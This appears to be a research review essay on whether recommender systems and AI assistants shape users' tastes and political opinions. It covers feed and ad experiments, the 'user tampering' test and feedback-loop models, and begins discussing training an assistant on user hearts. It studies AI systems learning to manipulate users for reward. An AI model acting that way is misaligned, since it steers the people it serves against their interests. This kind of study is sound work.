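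Listeners who heard more ads spent fewer hours with Pandora, listened on fewer days and were less likely to be listening at all in the final month. A one-month experiment would have shown the right direction but only about a third of the effect, and a company needs the size of the effect to decide how many ads to run. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise and the effect on paid subscriptions took under six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

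Pandora's figures don't isolate changes in listeners as Google's do, because the groups were still hearing different numbers of ads when the company compared them. Goli and colleagues suggest that people need time to notice a modest increase in ads, and that music listening is a habit, so listening less one month weakens the habit the next. Only the second explanation involves a change in how much a person wants to listen. More ads also led more people to pay for the version without them, which looks like a sensible response by people who liked the music as much as ever.

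LinkedIn copied Google's second design to test ads in its feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine (the usual setting was six) and kept ad quality the same. About a million members had each setting permanently, and about 50 million others formed the randomised groups. In the comparison for the shortest gap, members of the randomised group had a 0.42% chance of getting the denser feed and otherwise saw the usual one.

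After about three months, members who were used to more ads clicked on a smaller share of them than members who were shown the same dense feed but didn't usually see it. Members used to fewer ads clicked on a larger share. So the number of ads alone can cause ad blindness and sightedness. But these changes were much smaller than the immediate effect of altering the feed, and most had not levelled off when the researchers wrote up the results.

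Yan and colleagues also found that the difference in ad clicking among daily members was large from the start and then stayed flat, while among less active members it grew over time. They infer that active members learn quickly. But that analysis compared the permanent groups with ordinary members, so it mixes the effect of the page with the change in the person. Daily members may have reacted more strongly to the page and learned very little.

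### Facebook's group without ads

The longest of these experiments is at Facebook. Since 2013, the company has kept a random group of users who see almost no ads from the day they join. In 2022, the group made up 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used the group to study whether years of advertising make Facebook less valuable to its users. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

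They surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and offered each a randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that the offer might be real, and carried out 2% of the choices. The median amount wanted to give up Facebook was $31.95 among users without ads and $31.04 among users with ads, a difference well within what chance could produce.

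In the week before the survey, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may send people to other sites, which would reduce their time on Facebook without making it less valuable to them. The survey could also have missed some of the harm, because it covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month and so left out those who had already quit because of the ads.

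Facebook automatically records how much time every user spends on the service. Measuring what the service was worth to people required a survey with real money at stake. Even with more than 50,000 participants, the researchers could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10%, or $3.18 a month.

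## What field experiments show about feeds and opinions

Since 2020, several teams have given randomly chosen people a different feed and then surveyed them about politics. Two of the largest experiments compared an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. The argument from recommenders is mostly about tastes in videos or posts, which are different from political opinions, but Russell's boldest claim was about politics, and so is most of the randomised evidence.

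### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological "Following" feed and a "For you" feed, which an algorithm ranks and fills partly with posts from accounts they don't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to use only one of these feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X was not involved in the experiment. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 completed surveys before and after it.

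At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. This produced two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on for chronological users and one on switching it off for algorithmic users. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

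Switching the algorithm on moved an index of policy priorities and views on current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off had no detectable effect on the index. Neither switch detectably changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one).

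The table gives some of the answers at the end of the seven weeks.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Share of top priorities that are Republican issues, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
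| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The three groups that had recently used the algorithmic feed gave similar answers, and the group that had not was less conservative. This would be expected if the algorithm changes people's opinions and the change lasts after they leave it. But only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomised. People who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't, so the similarity between the second column and the last two could be a coincidence.

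The main result therefore comes from about 1,200 people. The reported interval implies a standard error of 0.043, so the effect is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and the experiment was only just large enough to reliably detect an effect of that size. An estimate had to exceed about 0.085 to count as significant, so if the true effect were 0.06, the experiment would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting it. The true effect may well be smaller than the estimated 0.12. The researchers asked about policy priorities and current news only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had held the same views at the start. The groups were similar in recorded traits such as party affiliation, age and use of X.

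The statistical evidence for the asymmetry is stronger than one significant and one insignificant result would show on their own. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. Switching it off instead moved the index by 0.017 standard deviations in the same conservative direction, so the effects add up to 0.14 standard deviations, which is about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

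### Following the accounts the feed showed

To find out what the algorithm changed, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by only 2.5 percentage points, from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts by even less, from 32% to 33%.

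Gauthier and colleagues propose that these posts had a lasting effect because they led people to follow new accounts:

1. The algorithm shows someone posts from conservative activists whom they don't follow.
2. The person follows some of these activists.
3. Posts from those accounts now appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.
4. Continued exposure keeps the person's opinions where they are.

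There is some evidence for the first three steps. Among participants who shared their account names, those who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not follow additional liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The researchers also looked at people's chronological feeds after the seven weeks, whichever feed they had been using. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference that was not there before the experiment. But only 599 people supplied these feeds. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, this comparison rests on about 150 people.

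The fourth step is an inference, because the experiment tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people. Nobody went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back again, although Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed.

Another difficulty is that Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016 and made it the default, so many of the chronological users had probably used it before they opted out. If early exposure had a permanent effect, their opinions should already have changed, and switching the algorithm back on should have done little. Either the earlier effect had faded or the feed had become more persuasive since they left it. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users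 towards more conservative political positions* (2026), adds that we can't learn anything from the experiment about people new to the platform, who are the ones with no earlier exposure.

People who opt out of the default may also react differently when they are returned to it. The chronological users were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge they couldn't rule out the influence of unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

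### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on switching off a feed algorithm come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the default feeds, but the researchers found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

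The feeds themselves had changed a great deal. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed reduced exposure to uncivil posts by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. If both kinds of content polarise people, the two changes could have partly cancelled each other out.

This result is consistent with the one from X. Both teams switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it and found no effect on political attitudes. Only Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X, also switched it on. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation, whether the algorithm was switched off or on.

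A second Meta experiment tests the idea that followed accounts keep people's opinions from changing. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, without changing the users' connections. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and views of the candidates.

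If only exposure to followed accounts kept people's opinions from changing back, cutting that exposure by a third for three months should have had some effect. Perhaps a third wasn't enough, or perhaps opinions last by themselves once formed. If they do, following new accounts would explain why people's feeds stay different after the algorithm is turned off, but it wouldn't be needed to explain why their opinions stay different.

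People who leave a platform stop seeing all of these accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, deactivation before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold. Both results fit the idea that the accounts matter, but people who leave Facebook also lose everything else on it and have more time for other things.

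### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for leading viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on a site they built to look like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

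In the first three experiments, each participant saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations agreed with the politics of the video they had just seen for half the participants, and three of the four did for the other half. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and immediately after it.

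The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But opinions mostly stayed the same. The researchers could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found significant changes in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction.

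Liu and colleagues call this arguably the most credible test of the phenomenon so far, and point out that 23 minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. But the treatments differed only slightly. A shift of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices replaces between a quarter and a half of one video with content from the other side, so a very small effect is about what one would expect.

The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, in which participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, but whether the videos were liberal or conservative did affect moderates. This counts against the claim that gradual escalation is especially effective at changing minds, at least within one sitting. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out an effect that builds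 up over months of personalised recommendations.

### Moving particular posts up or down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so some researchers instead use a browser extension that intercepts the feed and rearranges it before the user sees it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, a language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

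The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, three of ordinary use and seven of altered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. One part moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants' warmth towards the other party then rose by 2.1 degrees on a 0-to-100 scale (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). The other part added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. The two effects were oddly similar in size, given that the cut in exposure was much larger than the increase, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be quite different.

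The results allow a rough estimate of the effect of a single post. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and about 10.6% of the posts in their feeds were flagged, so a 91% cut removed about 107 flagged posts over the week. If each contributed equally, one hostile post lowered warmth by about 0.02 degrees. The reported interval implies that people's answers varied by about 13 degrees after adjustment for their earlier answers. Under the sample-size rule, detecting the effect of one post would take more than 7 million survey respondents per group. The effect of each interaction was therefore far too small to observe, but together the effects were measurable.

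It isn't clear how long the change lasts. Piccardi and colleagues asked about warmth the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness had changed while people were scrolling, but in that final survey neither differed detectably between groups.

A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X, for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, or added political content that the researchers hoped would reduce hostility. On average across the five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

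Under the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations from a single survey would take about 22,000 people per group. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they surveyed people before and after and compared changes within each person. The result was significant at the 5% level, but it warrants some caution because it was one of ten outcomes the team had committed to examining. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and the result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, since their extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

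Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly under the new rankings, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. If X was trying to maximise time spent, its own ranking wasn't the best available for these desktop users. This is a reason not to assume that a platform has found every way to increase engagement, including ways that depend on changing people.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, gave 2,000 users an engagement-ranked, chronological or diversified feed for eight weeks. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the diversified feed, which demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts, cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Lower exposure doesn't by itself show that the feed changed the people reading it.

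### Random posts in place of personal ones

The experiment with the most users took place on ShareChat, an Indian social media platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users, some of whom received randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the people most interested in such posts used the platform less. When these people saw toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

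So they stayed interested in toxic posts without the algorithm that had been supplying those posts. This supports Freitas-Groff's view that recommenders mostly serve tastes people already have. But a taste that an algorithm had created over several years would also last, at least for a while. As on X and Facebook, taking the algorithm away from existing users can't show where their tastes came from.

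### Preferences, opinions and habits

The most direct evidence that recommender systems can shift preferences for particular items comes from laboratory experiments. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people a rating that a system had supposedly predicted for them. Participants then watched a television programme or read a joke and gave their own rating, which moved towards the displayed number. In the experiment with jokes, the researchers raised or lowered the predictions by different amounts, and people's ratings moved roughly in proportion. The effect depended partly on how reliable people thought the system was.

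If a high prediction raises people's ratings, the system will appear more accurate than it is and will then train on ratings it has influenced. But people gave their ratings straight after seeing the item, so the experiments don't show that they wanted more programmes of that kind a month later. They may also have reported more enjoyment without feeling it.

The field experiments measure several different things, and few of them are preferences for content.

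| Outcome | Kind of outcome | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of programmes and jokes | Stated preference for an item | A displayed prediction |
| Ranking of policy issues | Political preference | Switching X's algorithm on |
| Views on Trump, Ukraine, gun control or the minimum wage | Opinion | Switching X's algorithm on; slanted videos only in a few cases |
| Warmth towards the other party | Feeling | Moving hostile posts, but not replacing the whole feed |
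| Accounts followed | Account choice | Switching X's algorithm on |
| Time on the platform | Use, which may become a habit | Most changes to the feed |

People may follow a new account because their preferences have changed or because they have just discovered it. Someone who has read only a chronological feed may never have seen a particular activist's posts, and may follow that activist as soon as the algorithm shows one. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinions, while Democrats changed little. If the same people did most of the new following, the algorithm may have introduced them to accounts they were already inclined to like. Their views on Ukraine could still have changed as a result.

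None of these experiments reports whether people come to respond more to the same content, which is the result most relevant to the argument from recommenders. An equivalent of Google's ad test for political posts would show an identical feed to people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm and people who hadn't, then compare their clicks. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, but the algorithmic feed is more engaging from the first day, so the rise doesn't show that people had changed. The experiments also don't settle whether training had selected for the political shift or only for posts with many likes.

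### Lasting early effects and other explanations

If an algorithm changes people mainly when they first use it, and the change lasts, then switching it off later will have no effect, even if it influenced them earlier. This explanation would reconcile the result from X with the null results from Meta. But it would also fit almost any null result from people who had used an algorithm for years, so those results can't count as evidence for it.

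This explanation doesn't fully fit the experiments that rearranged posts. Most people in them had presumably used algorithmic feeds for a long time, yet their feelings towards the other party changed within a week when hostile posts disappeared, so long exposure evidently doesn't fix every attitude. A chronological feed may be a poor way to remove whatever influences people, since it keeps posts from the accounts they follow and, on Facebook, brings in more untrustworthy posts.

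The platforms differ too. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, while political information and news were only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook in 2020. Even a strong effect per political post would be hard to detect if few posts were political. X's algorithm also favoured one political side, whereas an algorithm that promoted conservative posts to some people and liberal posts to others could shift many opinions without changing the average.

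The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Polarisation is the distance between two groups, so it wouldn't change if everyone moved to the right by the same amount. An index of conservative opinion would detect that shift but miss one in which the two sides moved apart equally. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St.Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may also be easier to change than political identities. A view on an investigation that has been in the news for a few months has had less time to become fixed than loyalty to a party.

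Seven days of altered ranking changed people's feelings towards the other party, while three months of a chronological feed did not. The type of change to the feed seems to have mattered more than how long it lasted, although 23 minutes on a copy of YouTube is too short to reveal much about habits that people form over years.

All of these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so Guess and colleagues' participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) raises the possibility that ranking algorithms change attitudes indirectly by rewarding people for writing more divisive posts. Both the treatment and control groups would then see those posts, so comparing the groups would miss the effect. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social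 media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed for all users made the political debate less segregated, a change visible only in the system as a whole. But this kind of segregation concerns who interacts with whom, and it can fall without any change in people's opinions.

A better test of lasting early effects would record new users' opinions, assign them to an algorithmic or chronological feed from the day they join, and switch half of each group to the other feed after a year. If early exposure has lasting effects, people who started with the algorithm should keep their changed opinions after leaving it, and people who started without it should change their opinions when they first encounter it. Facebook's group without ads matches the first half of this design, but for advertising instead of feeds.

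## Learned influence or side effect

Switching on X's algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative, but this could have been a side effect of showing posts that get a lot of reactions. The effect would be learned influence if the recommender had learned to favour those posts partly because of how they change readers' later behaviour. Only learned influence supports the claim that AI assistants could learn to influence users from weak signals.

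### The counterfactual test

Kasirzadeh and Evans separate what a system could learn from what it has learned. Influence is "learnable" for a recommender if its choices can change users' interests and some such change would raise its expected reward. This condition is necessary for learned influence but not sufficient, since training may never produce a policy (a rule for choosing items) that takes advantage of it. A recommender "exploits" influence if its policy differs in at least one situation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

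A small example shows how the test works. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* describes a hypothetical music service on which hearing one band makes people like another. Suppose such a service plays one song today and one tomorrow, and earns a point each time the user listens to the end. Song A is by a familiar band. The user finishes it 60% of the time, and the chance of finishing tomorrow's song stays at 60%. Song B is less familiar, so the user finishes it only 50% of the time, but hearing it raises tomorrow's chance to 75%.

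A myopic system plays A, because 0.60 is more than 0.50. Over two days, A earns 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 points and B earns 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25, so a system that counts both days equally plays B. If a point tomorrow is worth γ points today, B is better when its gain of 0.15γ from tomorrow exceeds its loss of 0.10 today, which happens when γ is above about 0.67.

If B had no effect on the user, tomorrow's chance would be 60% whatever the service played today. B's total would fall to 1.10, and the two-day system would switch to A. That system plays B only because B changes the user, so it exploits influence. The myopic system plays A whether or not B affects the user. The table compares A with B and two other songs.

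| Alternative to A | Finished today | Finished tomorrow | Myopic choice | Two-day choice | Two-day choice if songs had no later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, unfamiliar but taste-changing | 50% | 75% | A | B | A |
| C, popular and taste-changing | 65% | 75% | C | C | C |
| D, catchy but soon tiresome | 65% | 45% | D | A | D |

Song C changes users' tastes as much as song B does, but both systems would play C even if it changed nothing, because it earns a point today. The change is therefore a side effect. A researcher who measured only users' tastes before and after could not distinguish C's effect from B's.

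Song D works like clickbait. The two-day system avoids it because the song would put users off. Avoiding it also counts as exploiting influence under the definition, although most people would call it better service. Kasirzadeh and Evans's name for the behaviour, "user tampering", is therefore harsher than their definition. YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 was a similar choice. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but retention later rose.

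Taken literally, the test also includes systems that merely adapt. If conspiracy videos make people want more of them, a myopic recommender will learn from clicks to offer more to anyone who has watched several. Without that effect, the same viewing history would predict less interest, and training would produce a different policy. But training did not reward the recommender for causing the change. A stricter test is whether a system gives up clicks now for later ones that depend on the user having changed, as the two-day system does with song B. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also met this test, because it showed people posts they rarely clicked on in order to polarise them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses a related check, which is to change how people react and see whether the system adjusts to keep or increase its influence.

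### How feedback loops amplify tastes

A recommender can strengthen people's tastes even if its training gives no reward for doing so. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled this at Facebook and Harvard for a common type of recommender. The loop runs as follows:

1. The system recommends an item, favouring those it predicts the user will like.
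2. The user reacts. People in the model tend to reinforce their own tastes, so they like the items that suit them a little more than the system predicts, and the others a little less.
3. The system adjusts its predictions to fit these reactions, which makes the predictions more extreme.
4. The user's tastes again move slightly beyond the predictions.

Although the training rewards only accurate prediction, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the process never settles unless the user starts with no preferences. In their simulations, users became almost certain to like some items and reject the rest. Even when one type of content made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, the system recommended it increasingly often to users who had some initial interest in it.

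The model comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it treats users' tastes as always more extreme than the system's estimate. The drift is also large at the setting used for most of the simulation results. If the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like an item, the true chance under the formula is 79%. The proof also covers much weaker drift, but it doesn't show how fast amplification happens, so it could take weeks or decades on a real platform.

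Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a simpler rule. As in Carroll, Russell and colleagues' simulation, a user's preferences *p* and an item *q* are directions, written here as arrows of length one, and the user's affinity for the item, *p* · *q*, runs from −1 to 1. After each viewing, the user's preferences become

*p* + η(*p* · *q*)*q*, rescaled to length one.

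Each viewing moves *p* towards an item that the user likes or away from one that the user dislikes, and η sets how far. If the system keeps recommending the same item, the tangent of the angle between *p* and *q* shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.01 and an initial affinity of 0.5, the first viewing raises affinity by only 0.004, but after 128 viewings it reaches 0.9.

Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising affinity is almost trivial in their model. A system can pick anything the user slightly likes and repeat it until the user loves it. The best single item to repeat is the one the user likes most at the start, which a myopic system would also choose. So, as with song C, people change a great deal but planning ahead adds little.

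In this model, a recommender has to act deliberately to keep people's tastes the same. Recommending even the closest available match shifts a user's tastes towards that item, so Dean and Morgenstern choose items at random, in proportions that make the shifts cancel out. The system first has to work out the user's initial preferences. The model leaves out boredom with repetition, which works against the loop in real users.

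Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They chose users who had been shown a week of videos in which more than 25% contained borderline nudity. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the feeds of an equally large control group unchanged. Over three weeks, likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% in the treated group. If the recommender had learned to build up this taste to get more interactions, demoting the videos should have reduced interactions. The result fits a feedback loop that recommended too many of these videos better than it fits learned influence, although the ranking may have served another goal, such as watch time. The experiment also didn't test whether these users' tastes had ever changed.

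### Training, tuning and launch decisions

A model's own training is only one of the ways in which a company could select for influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish learning from steering. A company learns when it trains a model on data it already has and treats users' behaviour as given. It steers when it chooses a model by the results after release, which include any change that the model causes in users. In terms of prediction error,

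error after release = error on existing data + change in error because users react.

Training on old data reduces only the first term on the right, while an A/B test measures the total. Hardt and colleagues prove that the possible gain from steering is limited by the company's "performative power", the largest average change in users' data that any of its available models could cause. A company with little power over its users can therefore do almost as well by training on old data as by steering them. But this power includes more than shifts in preferences, since moving a video up the page changes what people watch without changing what they want.

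YouTube's ranking system does more than predict a user's next response. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network, with roughly 10,000 parameters, that estimates how much more satisfaction will follow if a user clicks on a video than if the user leaves the page. It trains continuously on what people did over the past few days, so it could learn that a certain topic leads to more viewing two days later, but it would miss a change that takes a month. It could also mistake people who were already keen viewers for people whose habits had changed. When YouTube first launched a simple version, its measure of long-term satisfaction rose by 0.21% (confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%), but this could reflect better matching of videos to users rather than influence on them.

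Companies also tune the weights in a feed's ranking score, and Wu and colleagues report that Meta, like Pinterest and Kuaishou, does this with automated search. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that Twitter kept its weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so often. Tuning weights on live users steers them, but crudely. More weight on comments might make people more argumentative, for example, but no weight corresponds to what a particular video does to its viewers. Cunningham and colleagues, who report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, found no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary logs are confounded.

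Staff then decide which versions to launch, usually after tests of one or two weeks. Many companies also keep a holdback, a group of users who don't receive new features for six to twelve months. Slow effects can keep developing after a launch test ends. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

| Source of selection | What it compares | How far ahead it looks | Lasting shifts it could detect |
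|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the next response | Items | Seconds or minutes | None, though it adapts to users who have changed |
| Training on later behaviour, as at YouTube | Items | A few days | Shifts that appear within days and follow from a general type of content |
| Tuning of weights | Types of engagement | Usually days or weeks | Broad shifts linked to one type of engagement |
| Launch decisions | Versions of the product | One or two weeks | Large shifts that appear quickly |
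| Holdbacks | Many launches together | Six to twelve months | Slow shifts, but not which launch caused them |

The holdback is the most likely to reveal a slow change in users, but staff learn the least from it about the cause. Companies are therefore most likely to select for influence that shows up within days.

All of these processes measure behaviour, and companies are unlikely to be able to select on attitudes directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

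### When retention selects a side effect

Freitas-Groff doubted that current systems act on their incentive to influence people. Someone who shares Russell's worry can reply that whether they do makes no difference to the people affected. If a feed slightly moves the opinions of 100 million people, the total change is large even if no model was rewarded for it.

A company's testing may also select for side effects. Suppose two versions of a feed predict the next click equally well, but one happens to give people a stronger habit of opening the app. A retention test will favour that version. After many such launches, the feed may influence users in ways that nobody designed and no model learned, but that the company kept because they brought people back. The company's whole process would then meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition even if none of its models did, because the company would have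 launched different versions if users' preferences could not change.

This reply is persuasive for habits, which retention measures almost directly, but weaker for opinions. X would have selected for a conservative shift only if the shift led people to use X more, and by enough to affect a choice between versions. Selecting for retention also works against influence that drives people away.

### What each explanation predicts

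A recommender's side effects depend on the material it chooses from. If feeds change people because angry posts get clicks, a system with different material or a different reward will have different side effects, and may have none. Learned influence depends on having enough data and a long enough horizon, so another type of system with both could be expected to learn it too, in whatever form raised its own reward. The side effects of showing popular posts are a poor guide to how an AI assistant will behave, because it writes its own replies. Learned influence in feeds would be a much better guide.

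The remedies also differ. A longer horizon stops the music service from playing song D but leads it to play song B. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that platforms became interested in long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, but may have made slower forms of manipulation possible by doing so.

### An experiment to separate them

YouTube already trains rival versions of its ranking model side by side, each on its own slice of about 1% of traffic. A platform with such a system could test for learned influence in four steps:

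1. Start 20 copies of the same recommender. Ten of them keep their own randomly assigned users for six months. The other ten share a pool of users, and the platform randomly reassigns everyone in the pool to a different copy each day.
2. Train and judge each copy only on what users do while it is serving them. Every month, replace the worst copies in each set with duplicates of the best.
3. Give the winner from each set to new, randomly chosen users for three months, and give a third group a chronological feed.
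4. Show all three groups the same feed, with no personalisation, and compare their clicks.

A copy that keeps its users benefits from any lasting change it causes in them. In the shared pool, all ten copies share that benefit, so none gains an advantage. Both sets choose from the same posts, so side effects should be about equally common in both. If the two winners' users click alike in the final step but differently from the chronological group, the recommenders changed people only as a side effect. If the two winners' users click differently from each other, selection has favoured influence. The common feed in that step removes any advantage a recommender would have from simply knowing its users better.

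Krueger and colleagues' context swapping resembles the daily reassignment but had little effect in their simulated news site, apparently because the copies of the site diverged. Drawing all users from one pool avoids this by giving each copy the same mix of users every day.

The final comparison would be easy to run. Suppose the common feed has 100 posts, users click on 5% of them on average, and individual click rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Under the sample-size rule, the platform would need about 14,000 users per group to detect a difference of 0.1 points, and 1.4 million per group to detect 0.01 points. The contests would be harder to run. Each produces only one winner per set, and that winner might be more influential by luck, so the platform would have to run perhaps a dozen. Running them at the same time would leave fewer users per copy, which would make tiny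 effects harder to select for. The platform should also ask users for their consent, because it would be trying to make a feed more influential on purpose.

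## Training assistants on user ratings

A recommender gets some feedback on almost everything it shows, while users of an assistant rate very few of its replies. Users of Meta AI leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues at Meta made the best-documented attempt to learn from ratings this rare, using a very large number of conversations to compensate.

### A million replies and 100,000 hearts

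The reward model's million training replies included 100,000 with hearts. Users usually give a heart to about one reply in 1,000, so collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million replies. A popular assistant can produce those quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Even at one reply per user per week, it would produce 100 million replies in about a day and a half.

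Meta's team chose hearts partly because they seemed to predict continued use. New users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and keen users may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

To check the reward model, the team used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a good correlation. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so this check doesn't show how well the scores predict hearts once an assistant is trained to get higher scores.

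The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety.

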